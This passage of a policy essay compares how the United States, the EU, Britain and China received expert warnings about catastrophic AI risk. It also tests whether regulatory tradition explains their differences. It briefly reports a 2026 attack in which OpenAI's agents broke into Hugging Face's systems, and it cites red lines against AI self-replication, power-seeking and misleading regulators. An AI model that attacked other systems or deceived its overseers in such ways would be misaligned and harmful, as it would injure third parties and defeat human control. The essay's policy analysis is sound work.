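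Of the five, Bengio came closest to writing his concern into official rules. But he was one of several chairs, and companies can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did. The Commission chose him after the Act had become law, so his appointment cannot explain why EU legislators included systemic risk in it.

### Meetings in China

Western experts have mostly reached Chinese officials indirectly, through scientists and conferences. Altman spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing in June 2023 and asked Chinese researchers to help make AI safe. Russell told US senators that July that he had been in China a month earlier, talking to the main institutions working on human-level AI. He thought Americans had slightly overstated the Chinese threat. He said he had sat on a panel in Tianjin for China's 50 leading AI start-ups, and that state security was the main customer for about 40 of them.

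The most sustained contact is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Western and Chinese scientists that began in England in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, Russell and their Chinese colleagues agreed on five "red lines". No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Nor should it consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things. Setting red lines does not require estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They work much like the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend, and inspectors could in principle test whether a system crosses most of them.

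Six months later TC260, the Chinese standards committee, published its first framework, with a warning that AI might copy itself and seek power. The warning is close to the first two red lines, and some of the Chinese scientists in the dialogues also sit on official advisory bodies. But the framework does not credit the meeting, and its drafters could have found the same ideas in many papers.

Hinton went to Shanghai in July 2025 for the fourth dialogue. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference there, he compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who has to be sure it will not want to kill him when it grows up. Premier Li Qiang, who opened the conference, spoke of balancing development with security and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. His proposal addresses Hinton's call for international work on safety only in very general terms. TC260 gave human control more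 prominence in September, but public documents do not show whether any official had Hinton in mind.

Amodei seems to have no comparable record in China. He has long argued for keeping the best AI chips out of the country, and his first recommendation to the senators in 2023 was to secure the supply chain to maintain the American lead.

### The making and reception of the International AI Safety Report

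At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US, the UK and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". All four governments have therefore acknowledged the hazard in writing, but the declaration includes no probability and is not binding. The signatories also agreed to support a scientific report on the subject, and the British government commissioned Bengio to lead it.

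The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) describes it as a UK government report with contributions from 100 experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. Its senior advisers included Hinton, Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of warnings about AI takeover. The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy. China and the EU were among those that nominated members to its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy, according to the front matter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

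The United States commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final text, as Bengio confirmed. The Department of Commerce had backed the first edition. The government gave no public reason, but it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before, so it may have objected more to the report's international setting than to its findings. Because the report makes no recommendations, backing it commits a government to very little, so the American refusal is more informative than the other governments' support.

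Britain published the report, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat. Less than two weeks after the first edition appeared, negotiators in Paris completed an international declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Yet Britain, like the US, declined to sign it, while China and about 60 other countries signed, according to eWeek. A representative of the British prime minister said that the country would join only initiatives in its national interest, and officials complained that the text did not deal properly with national security. The US refused for nearly the opposite reason, that it wanted less talk of danger. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

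The EU has mostly drawn on the scientists directly, as Bengio was drafting the Code while he led the report. In the summer of 2026 all 193 UN members met in Geneva for a first global dialogue on AI governance, with a report from a new UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs. The EU also asked for an independent scientific baseline, while the US took part only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

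China backed both editions. No public document clearly connects the report with TC260's list of dangers, though there is a good deal of overlap.

The report has not led directly to a rule in any of the four systems. Governments asked for evidence without recommendations. That probably made it easier for so many of them to agree, but it also let each one accept the findings and do nothing about them. Governments that want to act early and governments that want to wait can both cite the report's account of the evidence dilemma.

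### Hinton's closed briefing in Washington

On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing on AI for members of Congress. He invited Hinton, along with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). There is no public transcript, so accounts of the briefing rely on what participants told reporters. Sanders had invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report that draws on NBC and AFP.

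Hinton said that AI had begun to design better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed down. He said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set limits, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". Like Christiano, he gave a date and a direction but no calculation to support either.

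Kennedy was one of the few officials to mention a probability. He said that if there were even a 1% chance that AI would become an independent species superior to humans and endanger them, people would have to take it seriously, though he did not think Congress was ready to attempt a worldwide solution. This was break-even reasoning, with the 1% as a condition rather than an estimate.

Several bills were already in circulation. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems, according to Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, and SBS adds that the government could order a shutdown if necessary. Kennedy had his own kill-switch bill and asked the Senate to pass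 it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it by objecting. Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence and to halt advanced AI development until safety rules existed. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said he hoped to move a bill specifically on catastrophic risk but could not say whether the two parties would agree.

Three years before the July 2026 attack, Russell had asked the Senate for a kill switch that would be triggered if systems broke into other computers, which is what happened in the attack. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in response. The attack seems to have done much more than testimony to get the idea into a bill, though testimony may have made it familiar.

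### Four replies at the Security Council

A week later the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI. This meeting comes closest to a controlled comparison, because American, British and Chinese representatives heard the same speeches on the same day. The EU has no seat on the Council, and France's views sometimes differ from the EU's.

Altman told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to set common standards for testing. He also wanted an international system for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Bengio called the dangers real and imminent. He also disputed the companies' argument that competition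 forces them to hurry, because in his view their own choices created the race (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not ignore the company heads "because they are right". Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. Barrot also wanted an international framework. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The next day, Xi told Trump that both countries had a duty to keep AI under human control.

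Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, disagreed, saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global governance structure, and that countries should build their own expertise and share best practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He pointed to the American lead over China and promised that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

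In the published accounts, nobody from the four governments asked in response how likely a catastrophe was or what the safeguards would cost. Kratsios rejected the remedy but did not dispute the other five parts of the catastrophic-risk claim, including the hazard. Miliband accepted the hazard and a remedy, but he proposed the remedy in the G20, which cannot make law, and his government's list of bills at home did not include one on frontier AI.

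The Chinese reply had changed little since the Council first met on AI in 2023, when China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse". The American position had changed more. In 2023 the US warned against using AI to censor or repress people, and in 2024 its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Council meeting on AI. Two years later the US was the main opponent of new international mechanisms.

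Washington announced its channel with Beijing for AI incidents two days after the 2026 meeting, but Reuters reported that the two governments had been discussing such a system before Amodei spoke. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that his request led to the channel. The channel put no enforceable duty on developers, and neither did the other responses that autumn, the White House accord with six companies and the agreement that Trump and Xi reportedly reached on human control of military decisions.

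### Whom officials invite

Officials' choice of witnesses affects which views go on the record. Sanders invited three people who all consider the danger serious. The Senate subcommittee had heard a wider range of views in May 2023. Marcus told it that AI able to replace most human workers might be 50 years away, and he was more worried about unreliable systems and false information. Christina Montgomery of IBM said that existing systems were within human control and that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, the approach the EU had proposed in 2021. Both favoured regulation, so senators heard doubts about how soon such AI would arrive and what to regulate, but little opposition to acting.

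Yann LeCun, a firmer sceptic, was on the Senate Intelligence Committee's witness list that September, along with the strategist Benjamin Jensen and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has bluntly dismissed fears of extinction. The same month, the French government appointed him to its committee on generative AI, where he sat with Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. In November France opposed binding rules for the models. It also had a national company, Mistral, to protect, and its choice of advisers may have reflected that interest as much as it influenced the policy.

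Chinese officials also listen to domestic experts, but they do not publish a witness list that outsiders could check for sceptics. Clément Delangue spoke at the Security Council as the head of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Reports of the meeting mention no expert who doubted the danger.

### How much the cases can prove

No study seems to have systematically compared how several governments received the same warnings about AI. The cases above are a poor sample because they involve the most famous people and the best-kept records. They would leave out an obscure adviser who changed a minister's mind in private, or a committee that heard a warning and forgot it.

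The cases also depend on one another. Bengio testified in the Senate, led the international report, helped draft the EU's Code and co-chairs the UN panel, so four of the channels partly depend on him. The experts also made different requests in different places, as Altman did in Washington and OpenAI did in Brussels, so comparing the replies shows little about the governments. The models of 2023 were far weaker than those of 2026. A Senate transcript records every question, while the public record of the Chinese meetings contains almost none, so Chinese officials may have asked questions that nobody published.

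One clear exception is still enough to refute a general claim. It is hard to maintain that American officials always reject such warnings for lack of a probability, because a Senate panel took the warning seriously without asking for one and ignored the figure Bengio supplied. Britain in 2026 is an exception to another plausible rule, that governments regulate once they publicly agree with the experts.

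The cases cannot show how often a warning leads to a law, or why one government listened when another did not. They cover only five main experts and four governments, and the United States changed presidents partway through, so almost any explanation will fit some of the cases.

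## Is the regulatory tradition the real cause of the difference?

The obvious explanation for the four governments' different responses is their regulatory traditions: the EU believes in precaution, the United States and the United Kingdom in weighing costs against benefits, and China in direction from the top. A regulatory tradition consists of the legal principles, official manuals and settled habits that a government uses to judge proposed rules. If tradition decides how officials respond to a warning about AI, their response should stay much the same for as long as the tradition does. The differences should also appear with other hazards. Europe, for example, should usually have been stricter than the United States about uncertain dangers.

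A few exceptions would not refute either prediction, because a tradition could influence policy without determining every case. But tradition cannot be the main cause if Europe is no stricter on a fair sample of hazards, or if governments reverse their AI policies while their treaties and manuals stay the same.

### A hundred hazards chosen at random

In 2003 John Graham, who then ran OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, told European regulators that the US government considered the precautionary principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn". The same year the United States invaded Iraq because it wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Germany and France, which usually favour precaution on health and the environment, refused to take part. *The History of Precaution* (Morag-Levine, 2014) recounts both episodes.

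The point about Iraq comes from *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a book that Jonathan Wiener, Michael Rogers, James Hammitt and Peter Sand edited to find out whether Europe really is more precautionary. They measured precaution by how early and how strictly a government acts. Their case studies include ozone, chemicals, drug approval and terrorism (listed in Wiener 2014). Europe became stricter about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became stricter about mad cow disease, fine-particle air pollution, smoking and terrorism.

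Researchers who pick their own cases can easily find the pattern they expect, so Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues also drew a random sample in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They collected about 400 lists of risks, mostly from academic studies, merged the entries into 2,878 separate risks and drew 100 at random. Two researchers then scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004, giving +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell.

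| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The average score over the whole period was close to zero, and Europe was stricter all along for only 11 risks in 100.

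The later years of the study are arguably the fairer test of the hypothesis, because the EU wrote precaution into its treaty only in 1992. Europe's average score rose only slightly after 1989. The increase between the first five years of the study and the last five was equivalent to three to six risks in 100 switching sides. The score rose most for ecological risks, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.07 for health and 0.05 for safety. Ecological risks are the ones the treaty article covers, so this is the study's best evidence for the tradition hypothesis. But an AI catastrophe would mainly threaten health and safety, where Europe's average barely moved.

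The study has weaknesses. The researchers scored written rules without checking enforcement, and gave every risk the same weight regardless of how many people it might kill. For 12 of the 33 ties, they found no regulation on either side. They also scored the United States by a state's rules if those were stricter or came earlier than the federal ones. By that method, California's SB 53 would count for the United States, and the gap with the EU on AI would be much smaller than comparing EU and federal rules suggests.

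### Vogel's reversal

In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argues that US rules on health, safety and the environment were usually stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, and that EU rules have usually been stricter since. One of his summaries, the Scholars Strategy Network's *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*, gives examples. The United States adopted the world's strictest standards for approving new medicines in 1962, became the first country to control car exhaust strictly in 1970, and banned non-essential uses of ozone-depleting chemicals from 1978. The EU adopted a scheme to cap industrial greenhouse gases in 2003, while a similar proposal failed in Congress in 2010.

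Vogel gives three causes in another summary, *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). Europeans demanded more protection, while Americans grew more satisfied with the rules they had. US Republicans had supported some major environmental laws under Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush but turned against new ones, while European conservatives did not. American officials and judges began to demand stronger scientific evidence, while Europeans adopted precaution after a series of policy failures.

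Both sides agree that they reached different conclusions mainly because they chose their cases differently. Vogel studied business-caused risks that were costly, serious or politically prominent, so he left out terrorism and the strict US rules meant to keep the human form of mad cow disease out of donated blood. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues object that hospitals and blood banks are businesses too. They also found that at least 80 of the 100 risks in their random sample fit Vogel's definition because businesses cause them, and that only five of those shifted from stricter US regulation to stricter European regulation.

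Vogel suggests in *A more Sophisticated Understanding of the Politics of Precaution* (2013) that the shift would look larger if the sample gave more weight to important risks. Wiener and colleagues answer that smoking and fine particles, arguably the deadliest hazards in either book, have had stricter rules in the United States than in Europe since 1990.

Wiener's group has the better evidence about regulation in general, because a random sample can include hazards that nobody thought to write about. Vogel's cases look more like AI, which is a new and prominent technology that companies sell across borders. If his cases are the better guide, we would expect the EU to be stricter on AI than the United States, as it now is. But Vogel argues that the two sides changed places within a generation and that "a variable cannot be explained by a constant", so tradition still would not be the cause.

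The dates also make it hard to blame cost-benefit analysis. Vogel lists the American demand for stronger evidence as one cause. Wiener and colleagues reply that US agencies had been writing impact assessments since Presidents Carter and Reagan, at least a decade before the supposed reversal, and that the EU introduced them from 2001, in the middle of its strict period.

Both books compare the United States with Europe but not with China. Wiener's group counted Britain as part of Europe.

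### Changes of course since 2023

A government that changes its AI policy while its tradition stays the same provides a more direct test.

| | How AI policy changed | The tradition over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reporting duties for developers, October 2023; revoked, January 2025; voluntary accord, September 2026 | The 1993 order on regulatory review stayed; Circular A-4 changed and changed back |
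| European Union | Duties for the most powerful models agreed, December 2023; duties for high-risk uses postponed, July 2026 | Treaty article on precaution unchanged |
| United Kingdom | AI safety summit, November 2023; bill promised, July 2024; no bill by September 2026 | Green Book revised, but it still allows for benefits without a price |
| China | Loss of control last on the list of risks, September 2024; more prominent in 2025 | Still no general precautionary principle |

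The United States reversed its policy most sharply. Chun and colleagues count over 100 tasks for more than 50 federal bodies in President Biden's order of October 2023. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office and three days later told officials to review everything done under it. Neither president needed a benefit-cost analysis, because the 1993 order requires one for agencies' rules but not for presidential orders.

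In the same years, the Biden administration rewrote Circular A-4, the federal manual on regulatory analysis, and Trump restored the old text. These changes don't support the hypothesis, because a manual that each new president can replace is hardly a lasting tradition. Some of Biden's policy did outlast his administration. The AI safety institute that his Commerce Department set up kept testing models under a new name, as its British counterpart did.

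The EU's delay to parts of the AI Act is some evidence against tradition as the cause, because the policy changed while the treaty and the head of the Commission did not. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in 2025. Worry about competitiveness is the more likely reason for the delay. In February 2025 the Commission also announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. But precaution is a principle about uncertain harms, and the EU kept the duties aimed at the most uncertain ones. This weakens the evidence, because a defender of tradition can fairly count it as stability.

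British policy hardly changed when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government, since neither party introduced a law on the most powerful models. The Green Book cannot explain this, because officials never had a published bill to appraise.

China is the clearest exception to the idea that a government needs a precautionary doctrine before it will name an unproven catastrophe. Its standards committee warned in 2024 that AI might seize control from humans, although the country had no such doctrine outside fields like biosecurity. China's binding rules, however, still concentrate on political content, which is roughly what one would expect from a tradition of protecting the party's authority. But almost anything the state does would fit a "state-led tradition", so the Chinese case does little to confirm that regulatory tradition causes the difference.

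### Bradford's three models

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offers a broader version of the hypothesis in *Digital Empires* (2023), which describes three models of governing technology. In the market-driven American model, the government trusts companies, protects free speech and keeps its own role small. In the rights-driven European model, the state is responsible for protecting individual rights, democracy and fairness. In the state-driven Chinese model, the government uses technology to promote economic growth and keep political control. Britain has no model of its own in her scheme. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes the EU, the US and China in similar terms but gives Britain its own category, a flexible approach in which each industry's regulator adapts the rules.

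Bradford's models fit what each government worried about first. Chinese regulators began with services that could sway public opinion. The European Parliament insisted on adding fundamental rights to what began as a product safety law, and the Commission resisted, according to Chun and colleagues.

Bradford's regulatory models fit catastrophic risk less well. The United States, which she classes as market-driven, put reporting duties on developers six weeks before EU negotiators agreed on theirs. The governments of France, Germany and Italy, all in the rights-driven EU, argued against binding rules for AI models themselves. Bradford does not claim that her regulatory models are fixed. She expected the American one to lose ground and thought the United States might move closer to Europe. California has since done so to some extent, while the federal government has mostly gone the other way.

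Explanations based on these labels can also be circular. If an observer calls the United States market-driven because it regulates technology lightly, the label cannot explain why it regulates AI lightly. The label needs other evidence behind it, such as constitutional law or what voters believe about government.

### Rival explanations

Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, considered five explanations for transatlantic differences: the real merits of each case, political systems, perceptions of risk, protectionism and legal systems. They found none sufficient and concluded that the circumstances of each risk mattered more. For AI, there are at least six possible explanations besides regulatory tradition. Vogel's remark about variables and constants applies to them too, because a factor that has not changed since 2023 cannot by itself explain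 why a policy has.

Who has the legal power to act best explains the form that rules take. The political scientist Robert Kagan has long stressed how fragmented American government is, and AI policy is an example. No federal agency has a general power over AI models, but California could pass SB 53 without federal permission. In the EU, member states keep responsibility for national security. Chun and colleagues report that negotiators made sure the AI Act did not infringe on that responsibility. The EU therefore had to treat AI as a product on its single market. Legal power does not explain whether governments use it. A British government with a majority can pass nearly any law, but neither of the last two parties in office passed one on AI.

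Economists who follow George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want, usually favour industry interests as the explanation. Chun and colleagues report that the largest technology companies lobbied over the AI Act both publicly and covertly, and France's position in 2023 closely matched Mistral's interest. The location of the companies explains less. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California, which has passed one of the strictest AI laws in the country, and they were there both when Biden issued his order and when Trump revoked it.

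The reason US officials give most often is rivalry between states. Trump pointed to the US lead over China when he rejected international control of AI, and McGinnis makes a similar case against national rules. China's own framework lists foreign export controls among the dangers. But fear of a rival gives a government a reason to develop AI faster and also a reason to find out what its companies' models can do. In October 2023 the Biden administration tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China and, two weeks later, put reporting duties on American developers.

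Changes of leadership fit the American reversal better than anything else does, and they match Vogel's point about the split between the parties. They fit the other cases poorly. Britain changed its governing party without passing an AI law, and the EU lightened its rules under the same Commission president. Trump revoked Biden's order but also signed the accord of September 2026, though it is not binding. Leaders seem to matter most where they can change policy with a signature. Trump could undo Biden's order in a day, whereas the Commission needed about eight months and a new law to postpone part of the AI Act.

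Trust in the witnesses is the hardest explanation to test. According to Morag-Levine, Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, thinks that American agencies lost legitimacy in the 1970s by acting on inconclusive evidence, and that European agencies were less vulnerable to this. The best evidence about trust in the AI debate is that senators from both parties treated the warnings with respect in 2023, but almost only Democrats came to hear Hinton in September 2026. However, Sanders's name on the invitation may have put Republicans off more than Hinton's did. Britain trusted Bengio enough to put him in charge of an international report but still did not legislate.

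Public worry about AI, Vogel's first cause, does not explain much of the difference either. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 25 countries and found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a larger share than in Britain, France or Germany. If such worry were the main driver of AI rules, the United States should have had some of the strictest.

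For earlier hazards, Wiener and colleagues prefer the explanation that governments respond to particular crises and to the public reaction. Observed incidents are the closest match to that explanation for AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave all four governments the same shock at the same time. Within three months, members of Congress had a shutdown bill, six companies had signed the White House accord, China had added a section on AI agents to its framework, and Washington and Beijing had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, while the British government still had no bill.

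Some of this would have happened anyway. China had published a version of its framework every September since 2024, and the two governments were already discussing a channel. The AI Act, its Code of Practice and SB 53 also came before the attack, when there was much less evidence. Incidents therefore seem to explain when a government acts better than whether it does. The release of ChatGPT, a commercial success rather than an accident, prompted the EU's duties on general-purpose models.

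No single explanation covers all four cases. A change of president explains the American reversal, while legal powers explain much of the form the rules took. Britain's failure to legislate probably has to do with the dispute over copyright and relations with Washington. Combined explanations like this are easy to construct after the fact, and four governments are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

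### What tradition still explains

Both books reject tradition as the cause because they measured how strict the rules were. Morag-Levine thinks they measured the wrong thing. She distinguishes two meanings of the precautionary principle. In its prescriptive meaning, it requires officials to take strict measures against an uncertain danger. In its permissive meaning, it allows them to act before the science is complete and protects them from judges and trading partners who want more proof. The EU has mostly used the principle as permission, for example to defend its ban on hormone-treated beef at the World Trade Organization. Lawsuits to force EU institutions to be more cautious have rarely succeeded.

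She sees a difference on the permissive meaning that goes back to the nineteenth century. Under the common law, judges decided whether a smoky factory or a polluted stream was a nuisance, and they expected evidence of harm. In continental Europe, administrators had much more freedom to decide such questions. White phosphorus, used to make matches, destroyed workers' jaws. Finland banned matches made with it in 1872, and Denmark, France and Switzerland followed before 1900. Britain, which mixed both traditions, banned them in 1908. The United States imposed a prohibitive tax in 1912 instead of a ban.

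On this view, the strict American rules of the 1970s were one of several short departures from the norm. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol, reasoning that the government may act before it is certain of harm. Four years later, in its benzene ruling, the Supreme Court required proof of a significant risk. Vogel treats that ruling as part of a change, while Morag-Levine treats it as a return to the norm.

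One development since she published her account supports it. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling against deferring to agencies gave the courts more of the final say, as she would have predicted. A 1983 case about nuclear waste is evidence against her. In that case, the same court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and a prediction about AI takeover is surely one of those. She also admits that her comparisons with the nineteenth century are anecdotal. If every strict period counts as a departure from the norm, it is hard to imagine what evidence would refute her.

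Her distinction still applies well to AI. SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most powerful models require similar things of companies, but they differ in who decides when a company disagrees. The European Commission can fine a company directly, and the company then has to challenge the fine in court. In California, the attorney general has to sue, and a judge decides whether the company pays anything.

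How officials present a warning also depends on who has the final say. A US agency has to write for a sceptical judge, so it needs a statute that covers the danger and a record that shows a significant risk. Its task is easier if it can call the danger a threat to national security, because that exempts a rule from several of the current hurdles. This fits Wiener's case studies, in which the US took a precautionary approach to terrorism. An EU official writes for judges who mainly check whether she used the science properly. A British official writes for the Treasury and has to show value for money or point to a security objective that ministers have already set. A Chinese official writes for the party leadership, so a sentence from Xi's speeches helps him more than an estimate would.

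This applies only when somebody has to draft and defend a rule. Politicians at a hearing do not have to ask the questions the manuals prescribe, and most did not. If Bengio's "factor of 100" had appeared in an agency's draft rule, an analyst at OIRA would have had to ask how he calculated it.
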